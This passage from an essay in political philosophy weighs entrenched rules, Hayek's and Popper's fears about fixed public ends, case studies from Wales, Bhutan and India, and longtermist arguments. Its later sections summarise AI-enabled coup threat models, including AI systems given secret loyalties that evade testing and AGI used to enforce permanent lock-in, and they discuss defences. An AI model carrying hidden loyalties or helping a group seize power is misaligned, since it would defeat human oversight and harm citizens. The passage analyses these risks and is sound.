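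A better protection is to make the enforcer easy to dismiss. Voters can give a government control of the police and army and still vote it out a few years later. The citizens of Dreros did something similar when they limited terms of office. Technology can also reduce how much people need an enforcer. Encryption, for example, keeps letters private even if the police cannot be trusted to protect them. With a zero-knowledge proof, a person can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so two countries might one day check that each is keeping a treaty without giving their secrets to an inspector. These tools protect information much better than land, since code cannot physically stop a neighbour from taking over a field.

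The residents might instead make certain rights absolute, so that neither voters nor the warden could change them. But this would lock in the rights as one generation understood them, and new inventions can change what a right allows people to do. Today, letting people run whatever they like on their own computers may harm nobody. If computers could one day contain minds that suffer, an absolute right to use them in private would protect people who torture those minds. The safest rights are ones a warden cannot remove on a whim but the residents can revise when they discover a mistake, though no rule can perfectly separate arbitrary removals from corrections.

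### Whether neutral laws teach a way of life

Some critics think neutral institutions end up imposing a way of life even if nobody entrenches one. Koppelman, Williams and Pilkington (2026) argue about this in *Is Liberalism Inherently Authoritarian*, which follows a debate at the Danube Institute, a conservative think tank in Budapest. Andrew Koppelman is a liberal American law professor. The political theorist Jacob Williams and the economist Philip Pilkington are post-liberals, who think liberalism tends to destroy the freedoms it promises. The debate grew out of recent cases that all three dislike. An English court convicted an abortion protester who had held up a sign near a clinic, Finnish prosecutors charged a politician who had quoted a Bible verse against homosexuality, and police at Heathrow arrested a comedian over his posts about trans people.

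Williams does not claim that liberal philosophers want such prosecutions. He argues that their ideas lead there in practice, roughly as follows:

1. A state that wants to be neutral repeals its laws on private morality, and politicians give a jumble of reasons for doing so.
2. People are used to laws that reflect moral truths, so they take the repeal to mean that one private choice is as good as another.
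3. More and more of them come to believe in what Williams calls voluntarism, the view that a good life consists in choosing freely, whatever one chooses.
4. People who grow up with this belief start to see moral criticism of anyone's choices as a kind of harm.
5. Since a liberal state may prevent harm, it begins to punish the critics.

Williams's best evidence for the fourth step comes from British campaigners for a ban on conversion therapy, who he says want the ban to cover even "casual conversations" and "private prayers". He thinks this makes sense only if they value sexual autonomy very highly and believe that merely hearing disapproval can damage it. He adds that young people are much more likely than older people to support such restrictions, and that people's views on free speech have rarely changed much after their early twenties.

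Koppelman replies that voluntarism does not explain the wish to coerce. A person who cannot take traditional morality seriously may still let other people live by it. She would turn to censorship only if she also believed that people are too fragile to hear criticism, and that belief is no part of liberalism. John Stuart Mill, who gave the harm principle its classic form, thought it was good for people to have their moral views challenged. Koppelman's only slide at the debate showed a drag queen and a veiled Muslim woman sitting peacefully next to each other on the New York subway.

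He also points out that this intolerance became widespread only around 2015, long after liberalism began. Williams answers that truly neutral states date only from the 1960s, when Western countries began to repeal their laws on sexual morality, and that it took time for people brought up under the new laws to outnumber their elders. That shortens the delay from centuries to about fifty years. But generations replace each other gradually, so the theory would explain a slow rise in intolerance better than a sudden one. A stronger test would compare countries that repealed such laws at different times. Williams says that most of the necessary research has not been done.

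In his strongest argument, Pilkington says that whenever self-described liberals censor somebody, Koppelman replies that they are not really being liberal. If Koppelman always does this, no amount of censorship by liberals could ever count against liberalism. Marxists defend their ideal against the record of socialist states in a similar way. The complaint is fair, but it applies to Pilkington too. He thinks that liberal societies will inevitably descend into violence and that common sense shows this without a study, and he has not said what could prove him wrong either.

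Williams's first three steps are plausible, and many liberals could accept them. These liberals have already given up neutrality of effect, and a law that leaves people alone will naturally influence what they think of one another. The fourth and fifth steps are much more doubtful. Koppelman observes that nobody in the United States is likely to face prosecutions like these, because the country protects free speech unusually strongly. So even if Williams is right about what voluntarists want, an entrenched right to free speech can stop them from getting it. Williams prefers to look for non-coercive ways to offset the influence of neutral laws, but a traditional believer in a liberal country may still have good reason to want this liberal right entrenched as firmly as possible.

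### A constitution that machines enforce

Entrenched rules weaken over time because they depend on people to maintain them. Judges die, and their successors interpret the same texts differently. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could instead preserve even a complicated set of values perfectly, and that institutions built on AGI could pursue those values for at least millions of years.

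MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant government could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and make the country's police and military robots obey that constitution. It could store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

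He adds that the rulers might never have to die, and might be able to design the next generation to approve of them. A weaker guarantee fails when people's wants change, but rulers who could choose what the next generation wants would not have this problem. They would not even need to watch their citizens, because they would know that no one would ever rebel.

Lock-in could happen in stages. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the forty after that. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Well-meaning people might also try to lock in their values, since anyone who doesn't risks losing the future to fascists. Loewenstein used much the same reasoning to defend militant democracy. MacAskill suggests that the American founders might turn out to have shaped the very long-run future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence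 and then builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the 2022 argument assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Whether one could arise depends mainly on politics, not on what machines can do. Liberal democracies have elections, separate branches of government and individual rights partly to prevent any one group from becoming dominant. Goldstein and Salib do not see why people who benefit from those protections would agree to give them up. Groups that want to make a lasting bargain already have contracts and legislation, and they may not want promises that nobody can ever escape.

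They are right that the technology alone would not lock anything in. But the lack of a precedent is weak evidence against lock-in, because nobody has ever had an AGI to enforce a constitution. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to turn even a small lead into a decisive one. He also thinks lock-in could happen without a world ruler. A single country could lock in its own constitution and keep its share of world power, or two rivals could build robots that enforced a treaty between them. Free people might accept such an arrangement to protect their freedom, which was also the aim of the drafters of Article 79(3). Many democrats would be tempted to make an entrenched clause last for a million years if they could.

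Preventing lock-in may need a powerful enforcer too. In the post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that MacAskill wants civilisation to create enough central power to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values. An institution with that much power could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

### Protecting a vote and protecting a forest

Liberals can tell the priest's supporter that protecting a procedure differs from protecting a result, because a protected procedure leaves later people more to decide. If the residents entrench the forest, their descendants can never plough that land, whereas entrenching the vote lets them choose trees, wheat, high taxes or low ones, and change their minds later. In the language of game forms, people living under an entrenched vote are effective for many more outcomes than people living under an entrenched forest.

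Liberal institutions can also correct more mistakes. Goldstein and Salib point out that voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, even if they do not know which policy is best. The losers accept an election because they may win the next one. Some political theorists call democracy a "meta-institution" because people use it to change their other institutions. Santos Campos adds that democracy's legitimacy cannot come only from its results, because a democracy would then become illegitimate whenever another system would have produced better ones.

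This is a good answer, but it covers only part of what liberals usually want to entrench. The Basic Law, for example, begins with human dignity, which is not a procedure. In 1975, the Constitutional Court relied partly on human dignity to strike down a law that allowed abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. Many Germans thought the court had protected a basic right, but many others thought it had taken sides in a moral dispute. A constitution comes closer to fixing an end as it includes more judgments of this kind.

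The answer also doesn't help much if someone cares only about the closed question. The priest's supporter does not want to choose between wheat and trees. He may live under a priest with anyone who agrees to join him, but he may not make his neighbours obey one. This limit protects his neighbours' choices, and the council can impose it without judging whether priests are good rulers.

The hardest case is when everybody in the valley wants the priest to rule. An absolute ban would then overrule all of them, and it could protect only people who had not yet been born or who might change their minds. Those people do have a claim, because abolishing the vote, like felling the forest, is hard to reverse. A priest who has abolished elections is unlikely to let anyone vote to bring them back. This justifies making the decision slow and difficult. Sweden, for example, requires parliament to pass a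 constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. It is less clear whether this justifies making the decision impossible, since a generation that can never abolish its constitution also has to live with any mistake the founders made in writing it.

The case for an absolute ban gets weaker as enforcement gets better. The American founders' words have lasted partly because later generations could reinterpret them, and the German court replaced its 1956 test with the 2017 one. An AGI that always went back to its original instructions would allow neither kind of change. Even if those instructions required only a vote every four years, whoever wrote them would have settled permanently what counts as a vote and who counts as a voter.

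## Whether fixed public ends lead to authoritarian rule

A rule that settles a question forever may wrong people who would have settled it differently, but it doesn't have to make anybody a dictator. Hayek, Popper and Berlin feared that fixing a public end often leads to dictatorship. Hayek and Popper grew up in Vienna, and Berlin saw the Russian Revolution as a boy in Petrograd. Each tried to explain how decent people who wanted a better society could end up living under a tyrant they never wanted.

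### From a shared plan to a dictator

Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) starts with voters who agree that the government should plan the economy but not on what the plan is for. He compares them to people who promise to take a journey together before deciding where to go.

Suppose three councillors have to plan the use of all the land in a valley. One wants forest, another wheat and the third houses. Each prefers his own plan to no plan, and no plan to either of the others. So although all three believe in planning, every plan would lose to no plan by two votes to one. Hayek thinks parliaments can easily get stuck in this way. Voting on one clause at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the parts of a plan have to fit together, and a compromise might leave the wheat without water and the houses without a road.

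The public then starts to see parliament as a talking shop and wants experts to take over. These experts have to choose the aim as well as the details, because parliament could not agree on one. Hayek has no objection to leaving the details to experts when parliament has agreed on the aim. If several boards each plan one industry, their plans will conflict, and people will call for a single leader who can get things done. Hayek adds that the leader's job will attract people who don't mind hurting others, because whoever holds it must decide whose needs to sacrifice.

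Dissent becomes a problem because a large plan depends on beliefs about facts as well as on values. If officials tell farmers to grow timber because imported grain will be cheap, a farmer who doubts the price forecast weakens the plan as much as one who doesn't want to grow timber. Hayek quotes the British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who admired the Soviet Union but reported that people in Soviet enterprises treated public doubt about the plan as disloyalty or even treachery. He also quotes an official appeal to chess players to finish with "the neutrality of chess", without saying whether it came from Germany or Russia.

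This argument is mainly about how much of life a plan covers. Hayek accepts that citizens can pursue common ends where they agree, and he expects them to agree most easily on things that serve many purposes, such as roads. A hundred acres of woodland requires far less agreement, and far fewer facts, than a planned economy. He also thinks the danger begins well short of full state ownership. In 1928, German authorities controlled the use of 53 per cent of national income, which he believes gave them indirect control over almost everything else.

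In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper argues that anyone who rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint needs strong central power, because the parts must change together. The work will upset many people, so the rulers have to ignore a lot of complaints, and they may miss the ones that would have shown the design was failing. The work will probably also take longer than a lifetime. If the next rulers have a different ideal, all the sacrifices will have been for nothing, so the founders have a reason to stop anyone from changing the original one.

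In a 1947 lecture, *Utopia and Violence*, Popper added that reason can help people choose means but cannot settle disputes about ultimate ends. Two utopians with different ideals can't prove each other wrong, so each has to convert the other or crush him. Popper preferred piecemeal engineering because people can recognise hunger and disease as evils without agreeing on an ideal society. He allowed blueprints for single institutions, such as health insurance, since a mistake in one does limited damage and people can correct it.

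Popper exaggerates when he treats proof and violence as the only ways to settle disagreements about ends. People who can't settle a question by argument can vote on it, compromise or live apart. These remedies are less useful to someone with a blueprint for the whole of society, because half a blueprint may be worthless. But aiming to remove a concrete evil instead doesn't by itself prevent violence. Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency in 2016 after promising to stamp out the drug trade, and by his government's own count, police killed more than 6,000 people in the anti-drug campaign.

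In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), Berlin explains why even kind people might approve of the killing. If they believed it would make humanity just, happy and harmonious forever, no number of deaths would seem too many. Sacrificing one generation would seem justified if a thousand others could live in harmony. Rulers may even tell themselves that they are not forcing anyone, because their victims would agree if they understood their own real interests.

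The calculation works only if the rulers are confident that the harmony is possible and that this sacrifice will bring it about. If they put the chance at one in ten thousand, a thousand happy generations no longer outweigh the loss of one. Berlin's argument also applies only to some tyrants, since a general can shoot his opponents to stay in office without having any vision of an ideal society.

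### Planned economies and welfare states

The Soviet-type economies fit Hayek's description well, but the dictatorship usually came before the planning. The Soviet Union planned nearly its whole economy from 1928, and by the early 1950s it held about two and a half million people in camps and labour colonies. The countries of Eastern Europe, North Korea and Cuba also combined central planning with one-party rule. However, the Bolsheviks had dissolved Russia's elected Constituent Assembly in January 1918, ten years before the first five-year plan, and Soviet power put most of the East European parties in office. These cases are therefore better evidence that dictators choose central planning than that it leads to dictatorship.

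Czechoslovakia came closer to a real test. It nationalised its banks, mines and large factories in 1945, held a competitive election in 1946 and fell to a Communist coup in 1948. But the Communists already controlled the interior ministry and had Stalin's support, so planning may have had little to do with the coup.

Elected governments elsewhere moved partway toward a state-run economy and stayed democratic. Britain's Labour government of 1945 to 1951 nationalised coal, the railways, electricity, gas and steel, about a fifth of the economy, and voters then removed it. Sweden left most industry in private hands, but its public spending had passed 60 per cent of GDP by the early 1980s, well above the German figure that had alarmed Hayek. The Social Democrats, who had led almost every Swedish government since 1932, lost the 1976 election and handed over power peacefully.

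Whether this refutes Hayek depends on what he predicted. Farrant and McPhail (2010), in *Does F.A. Hayek's Road to Serfdom Deserve to Make a Comeback?*, say he held that even the American welfare state would lead to totalitarian government, which it has not. Caldwell (2010), in *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State*, replies that *The Road to Serfdom* attacked state ownership of the means of production, which no democratically elected government had tried to introduce in full. Caldwell thinks Hayek turned to the welfare state only in later books, where he expected many small interventions to gradually erode liberty. Caldwell calls this a warning rather than a testable prediction.

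Hayek made the dispute harder to settle in his reply to people who thought post-war Britain had proved him wrong, which Crooked Timber's *Hayek and the Welfare State, Yet Again* (2012) quotes. He conceded that six years of socialist government had produced nothing like a totalitarian state, but said the most important effect of government control was a change in people's character, which might take one or two generations. His reply extends the argument to a country that had nationalised only part of its economy, and suggests roughly when his prediction could be checked.

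*The Road To Serfdom revisited*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, accepts that Britain moved further in the direction Hayek warned against for three and a half decades after his book came out. By 1979 the country was poorer than it could have been, but it was as much a liberal democracy as its peers. Caldwell is right about the book's main target, but on his reading no democracy has tested its argument. The broader claim about mixed economies has been tested and has failed.

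Makovi (2016), in *The Freedom of the Prices*, defends Hayek on different grounds. He points out that Hayek valued economic liberty above the right to vote, so a government that tells people what to produce has already taken their most important freedom, even if it holds elections. This makes Hayek's claim easier to defend but much less surprising, since planning then reduces freedom by definition.

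Offsetting Behaviour's *Caldwell vs Farrant round two* (2011), a blog post on the dispute, reports Farrant's explanation of why Britain stopped where it did. Farrant argues that British planners would have had to prefer totalitarianism to liberty to go further, and that otherwise they would have given up planning before any demagogue arrived. *The Socialists’ Hypotheses and The Road to Serfdom* (Benzecry, Jensen and Smith, 2025) found that many socialists of the time shared Hayek's fear. Oskar Lange, Abba Lerner and Barbara Wootton wanted to keep some private ownership explicitly to protect democratic freedom. They also feared private monopolies, because rich firms could buy political influence.

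So people whose governments had begun the kind of planning Hayek warned against could see where it might lead, and they could still abandon it. Hayek's admirers may reply that his warning helped people see the danger, and that a warning people heed will always look mistaken afterwards. Either way, planning leads to dictatorship only if something stops people from abandoning it.

Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith (2024), in *You have nothing to lose but your chains?*, used the Varieties of Democracy project's ratings of political institutions to look for countries that combined full state ownership with political freedom. They found only temporary cases, such as Belarus and Ukraine during their transitions. The pattern is striking, but communist parties ran nearly all the fully state-owned economies, so the effect of ownership is hard to separate from that of the party. Bruegel's *Are economic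 and political freedoms interrelated* (2018) likewise reports that no stable democracy has lacked a mainly market economy, but it also lists market-oriented authoritarian states in East Asia and the Gulf, which show that a market economy does not guarantee political freedom.

### Ideology and mass killing

Berlin's argument concerns harms worse than the loss of elections, and the political scientist Barbara Harff (2003) studied one of them in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* She examined when governments try to destroy whole groups of people, and whether the governments' beliefs make this more likely. Her study covers 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the authorities or their rivals went on to commit genocide or politicide, her word for the mass murder of political opponents. She compared these 35 crises with the other 91, using conditions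 one year before the killing began.

Six factors helped to distinguish the crises that led to mass murder from those that did not: the amount of recent upheaval, an earlier genocide, an exclusionary ideology, autocracy, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, and little foreign trade. Together they sorted 74 per cent of the crises correctly. This is only slightly more than the 72 per cent that guessing "no mass murder" every time would have got right, though that guess would have missed all 35 crises that did lead to mass murder.

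Harff defines an exclusionary ideology as a belief system with an overriding purpose or principle that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain kinds of people. She estimated that such an ideology multiplied the odds of mass murder by about two and a half, and that autocracy multiplied them by about three and a half. If a democracy in crisis without such an ideology had a 10 per cent chance of mass murder, these estimates imply that the chance would be about 22 per cent with the ideology and about 49 per cent if the country were also an autocracy.

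This supports Berlin less than it seems to. Harff counts an ideology only if it excludes people, so a government with the fixed aim of halving child deaths would not qualify. Her category is also broad, including strict Marxism-Leninism, rule by Islamic law, rigid anticommunism and doctrines of ethnic superiority. East Germany, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan qualified, yet none appears in her list of mass murders after 1955. Some governments on the list also had no great vision. Sri Lanka's elected government killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people in 1989 and 1990 because it was close to losing a war against Marxist rebels.

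Later work has weakened parts of the model. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, tested it with more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. After making them, he questioned two of its warning signs, an earlier genocide and the ethnic character of the elite. Nam Kyu Kim (2018) found that leaders who had come to power through revolution were more likely than others to carry out mass killings. That fits Harff's result about ideology, but revolutionaries have also just fought a war and made enemies, which could also explain the killings.

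In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), the political scientist Jonathan Leader Maynard argues that people who carry out mass killings rely less on dreams of a perfect society than on exaggerated ideas about security, and describe their victims as traitors and plotters whom the nation must stop. If he is right, Berlin's omelette argument may help explain Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge tried to remake the country, but it explains much less about an army that massacres villagers because it suspects them of feeding rebels.

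### Seven goals in Wales

Some states have written their ends into law without killing people to reach them. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 sets seven goals for Wales: to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, and to have cohesive communities and a thriving culture and Welsh language. The Act puts duties on public bodies such as councils and health boards, not on private citizens. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise these bodies, review their work and make recommendations, but cannot overrule them.

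The Commissioner can still influence a debate. Sophie Howe, the first to hold the post, opposed a new stretch of the M4 motorway around Newport, and the First Minister cancelled it in 2019. But he cited both the road's cost and its effect on the environment, so it is unclear how much difference the Act made.

The latest official evaluation, *Fit for the Future?* (2026) by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found mixed progress after ten years. The current Commissioner, Derek Walker, told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals. Nearly 350 people took part in the committee's public consultation, and few of them knew much about the Act. Some witnesses complained that organisations had learned to use the Act's language while carrying on as before. The Commissioner's office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector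 that spends almost £30 billion, or roughly half a penny for every £100 it spends.

The goals are also vague. According to the Caerphilly Observer, the Labour politician Mick Antoniw told the committee that the Act's drafters started with "sustainability" but switched to "future generations" because no one could define the first term, and that the replacement might be just as vague. This vagueness makes the Act less effective but also less dangerous. A motorway might make Wales more prosperous but less resilient, and the Act leaves that choice to elected politicians. They can also change their minds. In *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales expects the government that took office after the 2026 election to set new well-being objectives.

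The committee wants the next government to consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges against public bodies. That would make the Act easier to enforce, but judges might then have to decide how much prosperity Wales should give up for resilience. This is a very mild form of what Hayek feared, where a parliament agrees on a list of fine-sounding goals and unelected people decide what they mean. There is little reason to worry, largely because the Welsh parliament could still repeal or amend the Act by an ordinary vote.

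### Happiness and expulsion in Bhutan

Bhutan's 2008 constitution fixes a more specific end by requiring at least 60 per cent of the country to stay under forest "for all time". The state must also promote the conditions for Gross National Happiness, a phrase King Jigme Singye Wangchuck had used since the 1970s to argue that growth was not the only measure of progress. Under the same king, Bhutan drove out about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, roughly a sixth of its population.

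A 1985 citizenship law made many of them prove that they had lived in Bhutan in 1958, and census officials then reclassified those who couldn't prove it as illegal immigrants. In 1989, the king made northern dress and etiquette compulsory, and schools stopped teaching Nepali. After protests in 1990, security forces arrested and tortured people, and officials pressed families to sign forms saying that they were leaving voluntarily. Most of those who left ended up in refugee camps in Nepal, and the United States later took in the majority of them.

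The expulsions may have been connected to the pursuit of happiness. Bhutan's government came to treat the preservation of culture as one of the four pillars of Gross National Happiness, and it defended the dress code as a way to preserve national identity. A government that believes happiness depends on a shared culture may see people with a different culture as an obstacle to it.

The dates make a direct connection unlikely, however. Gross National Happiness was little more than a slogan in 1989. Officials set out its four pillars in the late 1990s and built an index only around 2008. Fear of Nepali-speaking political movements is a better explanation. In neighbouring Sikkim, a movement with strong support among the Nepali-speaking majority had helped end the monarchy, and India absorbed the country in 1975. Nepali speakers in nearby Darjeeling began a violent campaign for their own state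 in 1986. Harff classified Bhutan's ideology as exclusionary because of its doctrine of ethnic superiority or exclusivity, not because of its views on happiness.

The slogan probably did not cause the expulsions, but it did not prevent them. Happiness is a vague enough goal that a government can leave out some people's happiness. Bhutanese voters have repeatedly replaced the governing party since 2008, but the people the king expelled cannot vote. In 2025, the United States deported some of the former refugees to Bhutan, and officials there promptly sent them to the Indian border.

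### Specific ends, force and removable rulers

Wales and Bhutan both chose vague public ends, so vagueness can't explain why Wales ended up with unread reports and Bhutan with refugees. The two countries differed in whether officials used force against citizens and whether those citizens could remove the officials from office.

India offers a cleaner comparison because its end stayed much the same while other conditions changed. Its governments had set sterilisation targets since the 1960s to slow population growth. In 1975, the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents, censored the press and later postponed the next election. Officials then began to enforce the targets. Some states withheld pay from teachers until they had recruited enough people for sterilisation, and police rounded up men in some villages. Sterilisations rose from 2.7 million in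 1975–76 to 8.3 million in 1976–77. Gandhi held an election in March 1977 and lost, and sterilisations fell below one million in 1977–78.

The targets still mattered, because they gave officials a number to reach and a reason to use their new powers. An exact end can create this temptation even when almost everyone shares that end. The campaign against smallpox had to reach zero cases, since a few remaining cases could start the disease spreading again. In South Asia in the 1970s, some vaccination teams broke into houses at night and held people down. Their work helped end a disease that had killed hundreds of millions. The American plan to land a man on the Moon before 1970 was just as exact, but most people had to contribute only their taxes.

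| Case | How specific the end was | Force against people who resisted | Could voters remove the rulers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing, 1961–69 | very | none beyond taxation | yes |
| Wales since 2015 | barely | none | yes |
| Smallpox in India, early 1970s | very | some | yes |
| Sterilisation in India, 1976 | very | widespread | not until 1977 |
| Bhutan around 1990 | barely | widespread | no |
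| Soviet five-year plans | very | extreme | no |

Six cases can't establish a general rule, and countries differ in many other ways. But like the rest of the evidence, these cases suggest that force and rulers who can't be removed do more harm than specific ends. Elections are an imperfect protection, since elected governments carried out the killings in Sri Lanka and the Philippines. Voters may not object if the victims are people they fear or despise. A council that wants to fix an end for the valley would do best to keep it narrow, accept a few holdouts and make sure they can vote.

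### Rulers who need less help

Elections have never been the only way to remove a ruler, because rulers need soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse to obey. When Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, their commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work that rulers now need other people to do. According to Forethought's summary, leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to institutions, someone could give the systems secret loyalties that no test would detect, and a small group could keep the most advanced abilities in strategy, cyber-warfare or weapons development to itself. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, likewise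 wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to what most people will do.

Hayek thought planners would have to censor people because the plan needed their active support. But a ruler whose workers and soldiers were machines could let the farmers complain as much as they liked, since their doubts would not delay anything. He might look more tolerant than a Soviet planner while being much harder to remove. He could also rule out of personal ambition alone, without an official end of any kind.

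It would also make turning back less likely. Forethought warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once neither the economy nor the army needs human labour. A strike achieves little if machines do the work, and soldiers can't block an order that machines can carry out. These are forecasts, and a leader would still have to get control of the machines before anyone stopped him. But if a country waited to see whether the forecasts were right, it might be too late to turn back.

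Forethought suggests building AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. It also suggests giving citizens very capable AI advisers to help them protect their share of power. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders might be safer than a conscript too frightened to refuse them. But a government that can rewrite the law can use law-abiding AI against its citizens, and using several suppliers helps only if no one person can give orders to them all.

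## Whether institutions with no common aim reach good outcomes

A country can avoid tyranny and still waste its future. Suppose the valley has honest elections, fair courts and no official view of what its land is for, and its people are rich and content. They have no guarantee of reaching any particular good, because they refuse to fix an end. They lose little by this if nearly all free and prosperous futures are about as good as the best one. But if hardly any of those futures are that good, the people will probably miss the good ones unless somebody aims at them.

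### A future with one bad score

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a "mostly great" future, meaning one at least half as good as the best feasible future, is a narrow target. They think that even a future most people would call a triumph could lose most of its potential value through a single mistake. Their example is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live as they please, war has ended and nature has recovered. Its people might still wrongly own digital minds that are happy to serve, or ban the experiences that matter most.

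They suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, rather than their sum. If each factor is scored between 0 and 1, one very low score makes the product very low. The first row of this table uses six scores from their essay.

| Scores on six factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99, 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
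| The same, with 0.03 raised to 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 on every factor | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Five of the six scores in the first row are high, but this future has only 2 per cent of its potential value. Raising the one low score makes it thirty times as valuable. A society that scores 0.90 on every factor only just counts as mostly great, and a seventh factor at 0.90 would bring it below half of its potential value.

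Good futures are rarer if the factors vary independently than if they move together. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, each factor varies at random between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and the value of the future is the factors multiplied together. With five factors, the expected value is about 3 per cent of the maximum, and the chance of a mostly great future is about 1 in 1,300. If the five factors always rose and fell together, that chance would be about 1 in 8. Real societies are probably somewhere in between. A society that treats its people well may be more likely to treat its machines well, and institutions that correct one kind of mistake may help to correct others.

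The model also assumes that nothing makes up for a low score. That is plausible for a single life, since severe chronic pain can spoil the enjoyment of good friends and a good job. It is less plausible for a whole world, where different people can enjoy different goods.

Present conditions support the argument better than the model does. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the world today, including its rich and free countries, is a catastrophe by the standards of many moral views. Someone who cares equally about people everywhere sees millions of children dying each year of easily preventable diseases. An opponent of abortion counts more than 70 million abortions a year. A socialist sees extreme inequality. These critics can't all be right, and a country that satisfied one of them would appal another. Dictatorships also have most of the same problems, so these examples don't show that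 freedom causes them. But wealth and freedom clearly don't remove them automatically, and most people live with them quite comfortably.

### Views that are hard to please

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts very few likely futures as mostly great, and "easygoing" if it counts many. They argue that most plausible views are fussy.

Suppose value adds up, so that twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect civilisation that stayed in our galaxy would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Even a civilisation that filled all of them would have to use most of its resources in almost exactly the best way to achieve most of that value.

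A ceiling on value can make a view easier to satisfy, because a society could reach the ceiling and stop, but this depends largely on how the view counts misery. Suppose the view adds up good and bad things separately, one solar system of happy people is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and misery counts in the same way in reverse. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then fail to be mostly great if it devoted one star system's resources to producing misery.

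The remaining easygoing views subtract the bad from the good, then put a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these implausible too, because they imply that if a vast civilisation contained almost exactly as much misery as joy, adding one happy solar system could change its future from no better than extinction to mostly great.

They define value by gambles, which gives the reader a reason to resist their argument. If a wonderful future is less than half as good as the best one, their definition implies that we should hope for a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of extinction over the certainty of the wonderful one. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious, and add that it might still be wrong to take such a gamble with other people's lives. Anyone who finds even the hope absurd has some reason to hold an easygoing view. The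 argument also covers only views that can rank every pair of prospects, and for value pluralists there may be no single best future to fall short of.

### Whether people will come to aim at the good

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would eventually find the right moral view and want to act on it. If they would, even a world dictator might bring about a great future. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the paper believed this.

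Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that institutions with no common aim will reach good outcomes. People agree today about the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any plan. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for, and they may disagree. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

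The argument does not depend on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people avoid learning them, or learn them and don't care. If there are none, there is little reason to expect different people to reach exactly the same conclusions on reflection. Extreme wealth has not yet made people more generous, though it might. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a return of 5 per cent, and they give away about $50 billion.

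Goldstein and Salib reply that people who want to avoid unwelcome moral truths have to avoid conversation, so they persuade few others of their own views. This is reassuring only if open debate favours true ideas over catchy ones, a condition Goldstein and Salib state themselves.

Trade could help even if people never agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that some groups could share the same resources. If one wants people to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, they can build a society of people who are both. MacAskill expects less trade between groups with rival plans for the same galaxies, but Goldstein and Salib object that such rivals can still gain by specialising. If one designs engines and the other computers, both can reach galaxies that would otherwise drift out of range.

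Suppose a hundred equally powerful groups hold different moral views, only one view is right, and the other groups produce nothing good or bad. If one group, picked at random, ruled alone, there would be a 1 per cent chance of a perfect future. If each group had a hundredth of the resources, and value rose in proportion to resources, the world would be certain to get 1 per cent of the best possible value. The expected value is the same, so when nobody knows which destination is right, a ruler with a fixed destination does no better on average than shared power. But if value has a ceiling and a hundredth of the resources is enough to come close to it, sharing power makes a great future nearly certain, while rule by one group still gives a 1 per cent chance.

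Trade could improve on those figures, and threats could make them worse. If misery counts for more than happiness, as it does on many views, people could destroy most of the future's value by using a small share of resources to carry out threats. A majority could also ban something that a minority values above everything else. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his guess to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the arguments about agreement and trade.

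### Markets and elections

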